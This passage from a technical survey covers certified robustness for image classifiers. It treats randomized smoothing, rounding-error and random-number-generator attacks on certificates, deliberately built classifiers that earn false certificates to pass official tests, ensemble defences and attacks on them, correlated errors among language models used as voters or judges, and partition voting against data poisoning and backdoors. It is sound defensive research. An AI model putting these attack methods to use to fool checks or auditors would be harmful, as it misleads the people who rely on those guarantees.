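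| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 4.6 levels | 1.74 | 0.46 |
| ImageNet photograph | 150,528 | 0.66 levels | 12.17 | 3.19 |

Noise with σ = 3.19 has a standard deviation more than three times the range from black to white, while the systems in the previous section used at most σ = 1.0 on ImageNet. A smoothed classifier may be more robust in L-infinity than this conversion suggests, but the certificate cannot show it.

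### Whether a different kind of noise would help

Gaussian noise suits L2 changes because it has the same spread in every direction. Cohen and colleagues left open whether some other distribution would work as well for L-infinity changes. Two papers from 2020 give mostly discouraging answers.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved a lower bound on the amount of noise. They considered Lp distances, a family that includes L2 (p = 2) and L-infinity (p = ∞). For p above 2, the mean squared noise on 99% of the colour values must be at least of the order of

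d^(1 − 2/p) · ε² · (1 − δ) / δ²,

where ε is the radius and δ is the gap between the scores of the top class and the runner-up. The first factor contains the difficulty. For L-infinity it equals d, so the standard deviation of the noise must grow with √d, and a picture with four times as many values needs twice as much noise. If p were 2, the factor would be 1 and the number of values would not matter.

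*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) compares Gaussian noise with other noise drawn independently from the same distribution for every input value. It concludes that Gaussian noise is essentially as good as any of these alternatives in how the certified radius scales with d, even for p above 2. A developer therefore cannot avoid the √d in the conversion by choosing a different distribution of this kind.

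High resolution is less of an obstacle to L-infinity certification than the formula suggests when neighbouring pixels are similar. Blum and colleagues infer that the required noise will eventually drown out the useful information in a large picture, but this depends on what the extra pixels contain. Suppose a developer enlarges a picture by turning each pixel into a block of four identical ones. The L-infinity certificate now needs twice as much noise, but a classifier can halve the noise again by averaging each block. Similarly, noise of 3.19 on a picture 224 pixels wide is equivalent to noise of 0.46 on one 32 pixels wide, if the classifier averages blocks of 7 × 7. However, averaging discards fine detail that the classifier may need.

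The lower bound of Blum and colleagues also applies only to noise that gives a guarantee for every possible base classifier. Smoothing normally needs such noise because it treats the classifier as a black box. A method that uses facts about a particular network can avoid the bound. For instance, a developer can design a network whose output cannot change faster than a known rate, which gives a certificate without any noise but restricts the network's design. Voráček and Hein mention work by Zhang and colleagues (2022) that does this for L-infinity.

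### Rounding errors in certificates

The proofs behind certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The resulting rounding errors can make a computed radius slightly too large.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, designed an attack to exploit this.

1. Find the direction in which the picture is closest to the boundary between two classes.
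2. Move the picture in that direction by exactly the computed certified radius.
3. Try many tiny variations, shifting each value to one of the nearest numbers the computer can represent. Keep those whose computed distance from the original is still within the radius, and check whether any of them changes the label.

The first tests of this attack used linear classifiers, for which a simple formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. The attack should therefore never succeed, but it worked on about half of 10,000 randomly generated classifiers once the inputs had enough values, because rounding pushes the radius up about as often as down. On linear classifiers trained to tell pairs of MNIST digits apart, the attack succeeded up to 23.24% of the time.

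Some of these successes came from rounding errors in measuring the size of the change rather than in computing the radius. When Jin and colleagues used a guaranteed upper bound on that size, the success rates fell to about 5% for the random classifiers and at most 0.16% for the digits.

The violations can be extremely small. In one example, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the successful change had a size of 333.6087764918924. This difference has little practical value to an attacker, but it makes the guarantee false. Errors can also be much larger, and with inputs of about three billion, chosen to provoke rounding, the error in the radius reached the order of 1,000. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is therefore not a general solution.

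Jin and colleagues' own solution is interval arithmetic. The computer replaces each number with a range that must contain the true value, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up at every step. It then reports the lower end of the radius's range. This reduced the attack's success on random linear classifiers to zero, but they did not test it on smoothing.

### A disputed attack on smoothing

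Jin and colleagues also attacked smoothed classifiers. They used a small network that distinguishes the digits 0 and 1, and certificates with a permitted error of 0.1%. For each picture, they found a change that fooled the base classifier, then tried 1,000 tiny variations of it. They counted the attack as successful if the smoothed classifier mislabelled any variation within the certified radius.

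| Noise level σ | Success with 100 noisy copies | Success with 10,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| 3.0 | 8.81% | 0.38% |
| 5.0 | 17.00% | 2.56% |
| 7.0 | 21.11% | 4.79% |

Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this result and suggested two reasons why it might be wrong. First, Jin and colleagues appear to have taken only a majority vote over a limited number of copies, which can go the wrong way by chance. To show that a certificate is false, an attacker has to establish the answer for the altered picture with a confidence interval, as the defender does for the original. Second, Jin and colleagues tried many variations of each picture, which made it more likely that at least one vote would go the wrong way by chance.

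Suppose the correct class has 62% of the vote at the altered picture, so the smoothed classifier is right there. With 100 copies, the correct class loses the vote about 0.5% of the time. If each of the 1,000 variations gets fresh noise, the correct class will almost certainly lose at least once. With 10,000 copies, it would almost never lose.

The results fit this explanation. The attack's success rate fell sharply at every noise level when Jin and colleagues used more copies. More copies reduce chance errors in the vote, but they don't reduce rounding errors in the pictures, and they usually increase the certified radius, which lets a real attack make larger changes. Still, the attack succeeded 4.79% of the time with 10,000 copies, well above the permitted 0.1%, and nobody has shown that chance accounts for all of these successes. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how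 their success rate relates to the certificate's permitted error. The dispute does not affect their results for linear classifiers, which involve no random votes.

### Classifiers built to earn false certificates

Voráček and Hein doubted that attack, but they showed that rounding can break smoothing much more badly. The damage occurs when the computer adds noise to the picture, before it counts any votes.

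On a computer that keeps three significant digits, adding noise of −7.77 to a pixel value of 8.23 gives 0.46, and adding −7.78 gives 0.45. No noise value can produce 0.456, because the computer's numbers near 7.77 are 0.01 apart. A pixel that starts at zero can become 0.456, because adding noise to zero needs no rounding. The last digits of a noisy value therefore contain information about the original value.

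A classifier can test for this by subtracting a suspected starting value a from the noisy value x and adding it back:

F(x) = 1 if (x − a) + a = x in the computer's arithmetic, and 0 otherwise.

With a = 8.23 and x = 0.456, subtracting a from x gives −7.77 after rounding, and adding a back gives 0.46. This differs from x, so F returns 0. With x = 0.46, the same steps give back 0.46, so F returns 1.

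Voráček and Hein tried this on a single pixel in ordinary computer arithmetic, with a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5. Nearly all the noisy copies of a passed the test, so the standard procedure certified class 1 within a radius of at least 1.26. But only 46% of the noisy copies of zero passed, so the smoothed classifier assigns zero to class 0, even though zero is 0.82 from a and therefore inside the certified radius.

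The theorem behind smoothing fails here because it relies on overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby pictures, and rounding removes almost all of that overlap. After rounding, the exact digits of each colour value have about a 1% chance of ruling out one of the two pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. Even if only half of them are affected, the chance that a noisy copy could have come from either picture is at most 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about two in ten million.

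They extended the trick to whole pictures by building a classifier that recognises noisy copies of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures from their rounding errors. It returns the correct label for those copies and otherwise decides by the brightness of one colour value. The standard procedure certified it as correct on all 1,000 pictures at a radius of 3, although each had an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

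Such a classifier would have to be built deliberately. Voráček and Hein worry that a company that knows the test pictures could commit fraud by attaching this mechanism to an ordinary network to pass an official robustness test. They compare this to carmakers whose cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. For ordinary image classifiers, they found no substantial difference between standard certificates and those from their corrected procedure, though this does not prove that none exists.

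### A sound way to add the noise

One repair would be to check that no rounding error could change the base classifier's answer on any noisy copy. This is impractical for the deep networks people usually smooth, because the available bounds allow such a network to amplify a small error by a factor of about 10³⁰ to 10¹³⁰. Using interval arithmetic in the radius formula would not help with these counterexamples, because the votes that go into the formula are already misleading.

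Voráček and Hein instead avoid adding floating-point noise altogether.

1. Treat rounding to whole brightness levels as the first step of the base classifier. The smoothing theorem allows any base classifier, so it still applies.
2. Calculate the probability that a value, after Gaussian noise and rounding, lands on each level. The computer does this once, with as many digits as necessary.
3. For every colour value in a noisy copy, draw a random 64-bit whole number and use these probabilities to convert it into a brightness level.
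4. Classify the copies and count the votes as usual.

The noisy copies then contain only whole levels, so they have no fractional digits that could reveal where they came from. On the single-pixel example, the procedure certified a radius of 0.6, below the distance of 0.82. On the CIFAR-10 networks in the first table, certified accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

The extra time is small if the system generates one set of noise and reuses it for every picture. Certifying a CIFAR-10 picture took 9.82 seconds with the standard method, 9.87 with reused noise and 31.70 with fresh noise for each picture. On ImageNet, with 10,000 copies, the times in the same order were 8.65, 8.67 and 129 seconds. Reusing noise leaves each certificate's chance of error at 0.1%, but an unlucky set of noise could cause errors on many pictures at once.

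The procedure is designed for inputs whose values come in fixed steps, as in image files. For other inputs, Voráček and Hein suggest either a slower version or one that rounds the input first and reduces the radius accordingly.

### Tampering with the random numbers

Even the corrected procedure assumes the computer has fair random bits. In practice the bits come from a pseudorandom generator, usually part of a software library the developer did not write. Dahiya and colleagues studied what an attacker could do by altering that generator.

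The attacks modify PCG64, the default random number generator in the numerical library NumPy, which produces 64-bit numbers. NumPy turns each number into a Gaussian value. It uses eight bits to choose a slice of the bell curve, one bit to set the sign and the remaining 55 to pick a position within the slice. The most effective attack changes only the sign bit. Its strongest form makes every negative value positive, so the noise can only brighten the picture. Its mildest form flips every fifth negative value.

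Even the mild version raises the average noise from zero to about 0.16σ. With σ = 0.25, this brightens every colour value by about ten levels on average, which shifts a CIFAR-10 picture by an L2 distance of 2.2. The largest radius the system could certify in this experiment was 0.8, so the votes come from around a brighter picture that lies well outside the region the certificate is supposed to cover.

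A second attack alters the bits that choose the slice, which makes the noise smaller than intended. Smaller noise changes fewer labels, so the vote looks more decisive than it should.

Dahiya and colleagues certified 500 CIFAR-10 pictures with each version, using 10,000 noisy copies per picture. They compared the radius with the one from an unmodified generator wherever both gave the same label. The last column shows how many of 1,000 streams, each a million bits long, passed a test for equal numbers of zeros and ones, one of a set from NIST, the American standards institute. NIST expects a good generator to pass at least 980 times.

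| Version | Radius overstated by more than half | Largest overstatement | Streams that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest generator | – | – | 991 |
| Sign bit, every negative value | 28% of pictures | 81 times | 0 |
| Sign bit, every fifth negative value | 9% | 18 times | 299 |
| Smaller noise, strongest | 26% | 41 times | 0 |
| Smaller noise, mildest | 7% | 6 times | 309 |

The 81-fold overstatement comes from a picture with almost no certified robustness. Since no radius could exceed 0.8, the picture's uninflated radius must have been below 0.01. The strongest version of the attack also lowered the number of correct labels from 374 to 314, which an attentive owner might notice. An inflated radius does not guarantee that an adversarial example exists inside it, because even the uninflated radius is a cautious estimate. Dahiya and colleagues infer the danger of an inflated radius from Cohen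 and colleagues' figures for attacks beyond the certified radius.

The claim that NIST's tests miss the attack is true only for some sample sizes. The tests caught every version with a million bits, but they detected the mild versions only above 100,000 bits, and NIST's recommended minimum for the three most effective tests is 100. The mild sign-bit attack changes one bit in a tenth of the 64-bit numbers. In 10,000 bits, this removes about 16 ones, while the number of ones varies by chance with a standard deviation of 50. In a million bits, it removes about 1,560, against a standard deviation of 500.

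Testing the Gaussian values themselves is often more effective than testing the raw bits, because one wrong sign bit affects the Gaussian values much more. Under the mild sign-bit attack, the average noise in a single CIFAR-10 copy would be almost nine standard deviations too high. The mildest version of the other attack is harder to detect. It passed a standard test for Gaussian values with 5,000 samples, and Dahiya and colleagues recommend several such tests with about 100,000 samples.

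The attacker needs considerable access, because they have to alter the generator in a library or the hardware it runs on, or control a cloud service that supplies the noise. Someone with that access could often alter the reported radius directly, but if they change the generator instead, anyone who inspects the certification code will find it intact. Dahiya and colleagues describe a precedent in cryptography, in which the US National Security Agency got a generator with a hidden weakness into an official standard and the security company RSA made it the default in one of its products despite researchers' concerns.

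### Checking the generators that developers use

*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) surveyed random number generation in 13 machine-learning frameworks and related libraries and found no common policy. PyTorch uses one generator on CPUs and another on GPUs. JAX requires users to supply their own seed, which helps them repeat results but leaves security to them. Keras uses the fixed text "global_seed" by default. Some libraries take their seed from the system clock, so an attacker may be able to guess it.

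Most of the 13 frameworks check that the same seed gives the same output, but few check that the output has the right distribution. TensorFlow tests some distributions when developers use it through Keras, and JAX Privacy tests its Gaussian noise. PyTorch has a statistical test only in a module that its machine-learning functions do not use. Prabhu and colleagues know of no framework in this group that runs its random-number generators through a full set of standard tests.

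Only two of the libraries, Opacus and Diffprivlib, offer cryptographically secure generators, whose output an attacker cannot feasibly predict. Both libraries are for differential privacy, where predictable noise can expose private data. A smoothing certificate depends instead on the noise having the right distribution, and even an unpredictable generator can produce too many positive values once software has converted its output.

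Prabhu and colleagues also built RNGGuard, a tool that finds the random functions in a library's source code and replaces insecure ones while a program runs. Its static mode enforces rules, such as taking seeds from the operating system and using a secure generator for differential privacy. Its dynamic mode also runs statistical tests on the random values, in samples of 100, and warns if a result would occur less than 1% of the time by chance.

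In PyTorch, training a small CIFAR-10 network for one pass through the data took 15 seconds without RNGGuard, 22 seconds in static mode (47% more) and 132 seconds in dynamic mode. For training with differential privacy, static mode added 16.5% to the training time and dynamic mode added 650%. In a separate comparison for private training, running the tests alongside the training and checking only every tenth sequence reduced the time from 571 seconds to 108, compared with 55 seconds without RNGGuard.

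The static mode would probably not stop the sign-bit attack on smoothing, because the generator would still be altered even if the seed were good. The dynamic mode could detect the attack, but not reliably from one sample. With 100 values, the mild version would trigger a warning in roughly one test in ten, compared with one in a hundred for unaltered noise, so the owner would have to track how often warnings occur. Prabhu and colleagues detected a cruder attack, which replaced Gaussian starting weights with uniformly distributed ones.

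They did not measure how long this testing would take for certification, which uses far more random numbers than their timing tests did. A single CIFAR-10 certificate with 100,000 noisy copies needs about 307 million noise values. Testing them all for every picture would be slow, but a developer who reuses one set of noise, as Voráček and Hein propose, could test that set thoroughly once before certifying anything.

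## Ensembles of models against altered inputs

An ensemble of different models takes far less computation than randomised smoothing, because a few models may be enough. The protection it gives depends on how often its models fail on the same input.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose an attack fools each of three models on 20% of pictures, and the system returns the majority label. To keep the calculation simple, suppose also that there are only two classes, so any two wrong members agree. If the failures are independent, the vote is wrong on

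3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104,

or 10.4% of pictures. The first term covers pictures that fool exactly two models, and the second covers pictures that fool all three. With five such models the vote is wrong on 5.8% of pictures, and with eleven on 1.2%.

The table shows what happens to the three-model vote when the failures overlap. Each model still fails on 20% of pictures in every row.

| How the failures overlap | Pictures on which the vote is wrong |
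|---|---|
| Independent | 10.4% |
| Half of each model's failures are common to all three, the rest independent | 13.1% |
| All three fail on the same pictures | 20% |
| Every failure involves exactly two models | 30% |

The last row is contrived, but it shows that a vote can do worse than any of its members. Voting also lowers accuracy when the members are usually wrong. If an attack fools each of three models on 60% of pictures independently, it fools the majority vote on 64.8%.

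An attacker can make the failures overlap, often without even trying, because a picture that fools one model tends to fool others.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

An adversarial example transfers if the attacker computes it on one model and it also fools another. *TRS* (2021), which proposes a way to train ensembles, counts an example as transferring only if both models label the original picture correctly and the altered one incorrectly. The attack that Mądry and colleagues computed on a separately trained copy relied on transfer.

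Transfer depends on the gradients. A small step along one model's gradient also raises a second model's loss if the two gradients point in similar directions, which is likely when both models have learned the same task from similar pictures. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, S, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If S is 0.5, the step raises the second model's loss about half as much as a step of the same size designed for that model. *TRS* proves that, for two accurate models and an effective attack, the probability of transfer is at least

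C − k · √(1 − S),

where C and k are positive constants and S is the lowest similarity over all inputs.

Gradients at right angles prevent this kind of accidental transfer, but they don't stop an attacker who knows all the members. Suppose three members have gradients of equal length at right angles to one another. A step along their sum raises each member's loss by 1/√3, or 58%, as much as a step of the same size designed for that member. If the losses rise steadily, the attacker can fool all three with an L2 change about 1.7 times as large as one model would require.

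Attackers without access to the models in a defending ensemble can use an ensemble of their own. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* reports that attacking several models at once produces examples that transfer better to other models. It links better transfer to altered pictures that lie close to a local optimum for each of the attacker's models and in a region where the loss is flat. *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (2024) improves transfer further by exploiting differences among the attacker's models.

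### Combining weak defences

If each of several defences stops some attacks, running them together might stop most. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three such combinations against attacks designed for each.

Feature squeezing runs the classifier on the input picture, on a version with fewer brightness levels and on a smoothed version. It flags the picture as altered if the three sets of class probabilities differ too much. Reducing the brightness levels should remove small changes to many pixels, and smoothing should remove large changes to a few.

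The second combination is an ensemble of specialists. For the ten MNIST digits it has 20 specialists, each trained on only some of the digits, and one generalist trained on all of them. The designers expected an altered picture to split the vote, so that the system could reject it. An attack by He and colleagues minimised the summed losses of the generalist and every specialist trained on the attacker's chosen digit, and all of these models then voted for that wrong digit.

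The third combination consists of three detectors that the teams of Gong, Metzen and Feinman designed separately. It rejects a picture if any of the three flags it.

The table gives the average L2 change the attacks needed, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. The second and fourth rows are for two different undefended CIFAR-10 networks.

| Combination | Pictures | No defence | Strongest part alone | Whole combination |
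|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

The attacks on feature squeezing and the specialists succeeded on every picture tested. All three combinations forced the attacker to make larger changes than an undefended network would, but He and colleagues judged the changes still small and, in the attack on the detectors, imperceptible. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing as a whole appears weaker than one of its parts, the reduced-brightness version. The attack on that part alone probably missed some smaller changes that would have worked, since a picture that passes the combined check will normally fool that part too.

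He and colleagues also measured transfer between the detectors. Pictures designed to evade Gong's detector evaded Feinman's 96% of the time and Metzen's 43% of the time. A system that already uses Gong's detector therefore gains little from adding Feinman's. Pictures designed to evade Feinman's detector evaded Gong's only 21% of the time.

### Training the members to differ

Developers can try to reduce transfer by training members to have different weaknesses. The usual method against altered inputs is to add a term to the training loss that penalises similarity between members. Giving each member a separate portion of the data is mainly a defence against poisoning.

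In ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues described in 2018, the developer trains a single model on adversarial examples computed on several other models, so that it learns to resist examples that transfer. The other models are used only during training, so despite the method's name, the finished system does not combine answers from several models. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) applies adversarial training to an ensemble that does combine its members' answers.

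Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, describe four methods that train members to differ:

- ADP (adaptive diversity promoting) encourages members to disagree about the wrong classes. If all of them label a picture "cat", one might rank "dog" second and another "truck", so an attacker has no obvious wrong label to aim for.
- GAL (gradient alignment loss) penalises the cosine similarity between the members' gradients.
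- DVERGE trains each member on adversarial examples computed on another member. This resembles ensemble adversarial training, except that all the models stay in use.
- TRS penalises similar gradients and also large ones.

For two members F and G, the TRS term is

λₐ · |cos(∇F, ∇G)| + λ_b · max ( ‖∇F‖ + ‖∇G‖ ),

where ∇F and ∇G are the gradients of the members' losses with respect to the picture, and λₐ and λ_b set the weight of each part. The first part uses the absolute value because the lowest possible cosine is −1, which would reward members for having opposite gradients and so contradicting each other. The second part takes the maximum over all pictures within a small distance of the training picture, and training uses PGD to find it. The developer averages the whole term over all pairs of members and adds it to the ordinary loss.

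*TRS* justifies the second part with an upper limit on transfer. For an attack of L2 size ε that aims at a particular wrong label, the probability of transfer is at most

(e_F + e_G) / ( m − ε · B · (1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − β · ε² ),

provided that the denominator is positive. Here e_F and e_G are the models' average losses on ordinary pictures, m is the smallest loss either model gives the attacker's chosen label before the attack, B is the largest gradient, S is now the highest similarity, and β limits how fast the gradients can change. If the gradients go from identical (S = 1) to right angles (S = 0), the factor after B falls only from 2 to 1.71. Halving the size of the gradients halves the whole product. By this formula, smaller gradients reduce transfer more than different ones do.

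Experiments support this. The table gives the robust accuracy that *TRS* reports on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of PGD. The L-infinity budgets of 0.01 and 0.02 are about 2.6 and 5.1 brightness levels, well below the usual 8.

| Training method | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS, similarity part only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TRS, both parts | 50.5% | 15.1% |

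*TRS* reports that both parts contribute, but penalising similarity alone gave the ensemble no protection. The two best methods both include something close to adversarial training. DVERGE trains on adversarial examples, and TRS searches around each picture for the point where the gradients are largest. Some of their robustness may therefore come from more robust individual models rather than from differences between them.

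### What stronger attacks left

Yu and colleagues argue that even these figures are too high, because ordinary attacks work badly on ensembles, which obfuscate the gradient in two ways. Most ensembles average their members' class probabilities. A very confident member's probabilities hardly respond to small changes in the picture, so it contributes almost nothing to the gradient. Members trained to have different gradients also steer the attack in different directions, and the sum of their gradients may be small or misleading.

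An attack on the average also tends to fool more members than necessary. Suppose two members give "cat" a probability of 0.55 and "dog" 0.45, while the third gives "cat" 0.05 and "dog" 0.95. The averages are 0.38 for "cat" and 0.62 for "dog", so the ensemble returns "dog" although only one of its three members has been fooled.

Their attack, MORA, uses this by estimating at each step how easily each member can be attacked and adjusting that member's weight in the gradient accordingly. A majority vote would have been right in the example, but it gives the attacker no useful gradient. Yu and colleagues therefore replaced the votes with a steep but smooth function and attacked that.

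MORA reduced most of the ensembles tested to a robust accuracy at or near 0% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.02. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, a budget of 0.01 was enough to do the same. All the defences were at least somewhat less robust than reported. Training members to differ may still help against attackers who cannot see the members, but it has not replaced adversarial training against those who can.

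### Ensemble everything everywhere

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) started from the same weakness of averages. They trained ten ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and found almost no robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, whether they combined the scores by mean or median. They proposed a three-part defence that needs no adversarial training.

1. The system makes copies of each picture at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels square and enlarges them all to the same size. It adds noise to each, shifts it by up to three pixels and slightly changes its contrast and colour. A single network receives all four copies at once.
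2. Small additional classifiers read the activations at many layers of the network, and each gives its own scores. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that a picture altered to fool the final layer usually left the earlier layers' answers intact. Attacks on early, middle or late layers mostly affected only the layers they targeted.
3. A procedure called CrossMax combines the scores. It subtracts each classifier's highest score from all of that classifier's scores, then subtracts the highest remaining score in each class from all the scores for that class. The final score for a class is the third highest of these values, or the median when the voters are separate models of equal quality.

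CrossMax prevents one very confident ensemble member from determining the result. In the following example, two members score "cat" highest and an attacker has pushed the third strongly towards "dog".

| Voter | Cat, dog, fox: original scores | After subtracting each voter's highest | After subtracting each class's highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3, 0 | 0, −2, −5 | 0, −2, −2 |
| 2 | 4, 3, 1 | 0, −1, −3 | 0, −1, 0 |
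| 3 (attacked) | 0, 20, 0 | −20, 0, −20 | −20, 0, −17 |
| Result | Mean: 3, 8.7, 0.3 | – | Median: 0, −1, −2 |

The mean gives "dog" and CrossMax gives "cat".

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with the version of AutoAttack meant for random defences. Robust accuracy was 41% with the multi-resolution input alone, 53% with votes across layers and 72% with three such systems combined. The best adversarially trained model on a public leaderboard scored 74%. On CIFAR-100, the combined system scored 48%, compared with 43% for the leaderboard's best model. Their CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 pictures, so each is uncertain by about four percentage points. As further evidence of robustness, they showed that attacks on the model produced recognisable features of the target class instead of meaningless patterns, as is common in robust models.

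In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retrained the defence from its public code and first checked whether the original attack was strong enough. They modified the classifier so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example within the budget, but the original attack found one only 60% of the time. They also plotted the loss around a picture and found it full of spikes, most of which disappeared when they switched off the randomness.

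CrossMax also obscured the gradient. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a plain average, computed adversarial examples on that easier version and tested them on the real defence. Accuracy fell much further than when they attacked the defence directly. The next table shows the effect of each improvement at a budget of 8/255, on 100 images from each dataset.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
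| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the version without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from this attack and a second one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

None of these techniques was new. For comparison, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2017 under the same attack budget, although a stronger attack might lower that figure too. Zhang and colleagues could not test the combination of three systems behind the 72% figure because neither the models nor their training code was public. For the 72% figure to hold, the extra members of the combination would have to provide most of its robustness.

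The first version of their own evaluation had a programming error that allowed changes up to ten times larger than the budget. After Fort discovered the error, they corrected the attack and weakened their claims. They now recommend saving the attacked pictures to disk and checking them with a separate program, which would have exposed the error.

### Votes among language models

Developers sometimes combine language models from different companies, expecting each to catch the others' mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It used answers from 71 models to about 14,000 questions from HELM, a set of tests run at Stanford, and from 349 models to about 12,000 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models.

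On HELM, where each question has four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the models matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random wrong answers. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

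Models from the same company matched more often, but on HELM this mattered less than accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies match about 60% of the time. Sharing a company adds two percentage points, while making both models one standard deviation more accurate adds more than 13. On the Hugging Face questions, a shared company adds seven points, a shared base architecture adds eight, and the same increase in accuracy adds five. In 2025, Goel and colleagues used a measure that accounts for the models' probabilities and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

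Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer count as sharing an error. Accurate models make few real errors, so mistakes in the key would account for a larger share of the errors counted against them.

A 60% match rate makes a vote return wrong answers more often. Suppose three models are each wrong on 20% of four-option questions, whether one is wrong is independent of whether the others are, and the system abstains if all three disagree. If the wrong answers are random, the vote returns a wrong answer on 3.8% of questions. With a 60% match rate, it does so on about 6.4%. That is still much better than one model's 20%, but the real figure is probably higher, because several models tend to get the same difficult questions wrong. The match rate does not measure how often the candidate models are wrong together,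 so a developer should check that too.

Shared errors also weaken a system in which one model checks another. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company or family to mark the others' answers. The marker counted a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

These tests used ordinary questions, but an attacker would look for inputs on which the models fail together. Some evidence suggests that such inputs exist for models from different developers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used their multi-resolution method to make altered pictures, which transferred to large models that accept both pictures and text. According to Zhang and colleagues, the method works on models such as GPT-4, whose internal workings the attacker cannot see.

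## Voting over separate portions of data against poisoning

A vote among models fails when one altered picture fools most of them. The developer is in a better position against poisoned training data, because they decide which examples each model learns from. If each example goes to only one model, a poisoned example can affect only one vote.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned this idea into a guarantee. Their method, DPA, has four steps.

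1. Compute a number from each training example with a hash function, a fixed rule that always gives the same number for the same example. For pictures, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values.
2. Divide that number by k, the number of parts, and use the remainder to choose the part. With 100 parts, a picture whose pixels add up to 51,234 goes into part 34.
3. Train one model on each part.
4. Show a new input to all k models and return the label with the most votes. If two classes tie, return the one that comes first in a fixed numbering.

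The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the developer assigned examples to parts in order of arrival, an attacker could insert one at the front and move every later example into a different part. Training must also be deterministic, or a part that the attacker never touched could produce a different model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples within each part and use a different fixed random seed for each part. The different seeds make the models' errors less correlated and the vote more accurate.

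Inserting or removing one example changes one part, and so at most one model. In the worst case that model switches from the leading class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two votes. If the leading class has n_A votes and a rival has n_B, the rival cannot win as long as the number of insertions and removals is at most

⌊ (n_A − n_B − t) / 2 ⌋,

where t is 1 if the rival wins ties and 0 if it loses them, and the brackets mean rounding down. The certificate is the smallest such number over all rivals.

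Suppose 60 of 100 models vote "cat", 30 vote "dog" and ten vote for other classes. An attacker who turns 15 "cat" votes into "dog" votes produces a tie at 45. If "cat" wins ties, the vote tolerates 15 changes. If "dog" wins ties, it tolerates only 14, which leave "cat" ahead by 46 to 44. Altering an example counts as two changes, because the old version disappears from one part of the data and the new version may go into another. Either way, the vote therefore tolerates seven altered examples.

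The guarantee holds whatever the poisoned examples contain, even if the attacker knows the hash and aims each example at a different part. It also covers backdoors, so if the certificate for a picture carrying the attacker's trigger is large enough, the poisoned system gives that picture the same label as an unpoisoned system would. That label may still be wrong, as it may be with a smoothing certificate.

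### What each model loses

No certificate can exceed k/2, so large certificates need many parts, which leaves little training data for each model. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). The last column gives the number of insertions or removals at which DPA still guarantees the right label for half of the test pictures.

| Pictures | Parts | Examples per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
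|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

A model can learn something useful about handwriting from fifty digits, and the vote corrects most of each model's errors. Photographs are harder to learn from. Going from 50 to 250 parts on CIFAR-10 reduces each poisoned example's share of the vote, but the weaker models also disagree more, and the typical certificate shrinks. Nine changes are about 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 training set, whereas 448 are about 0.7% of MNIST.

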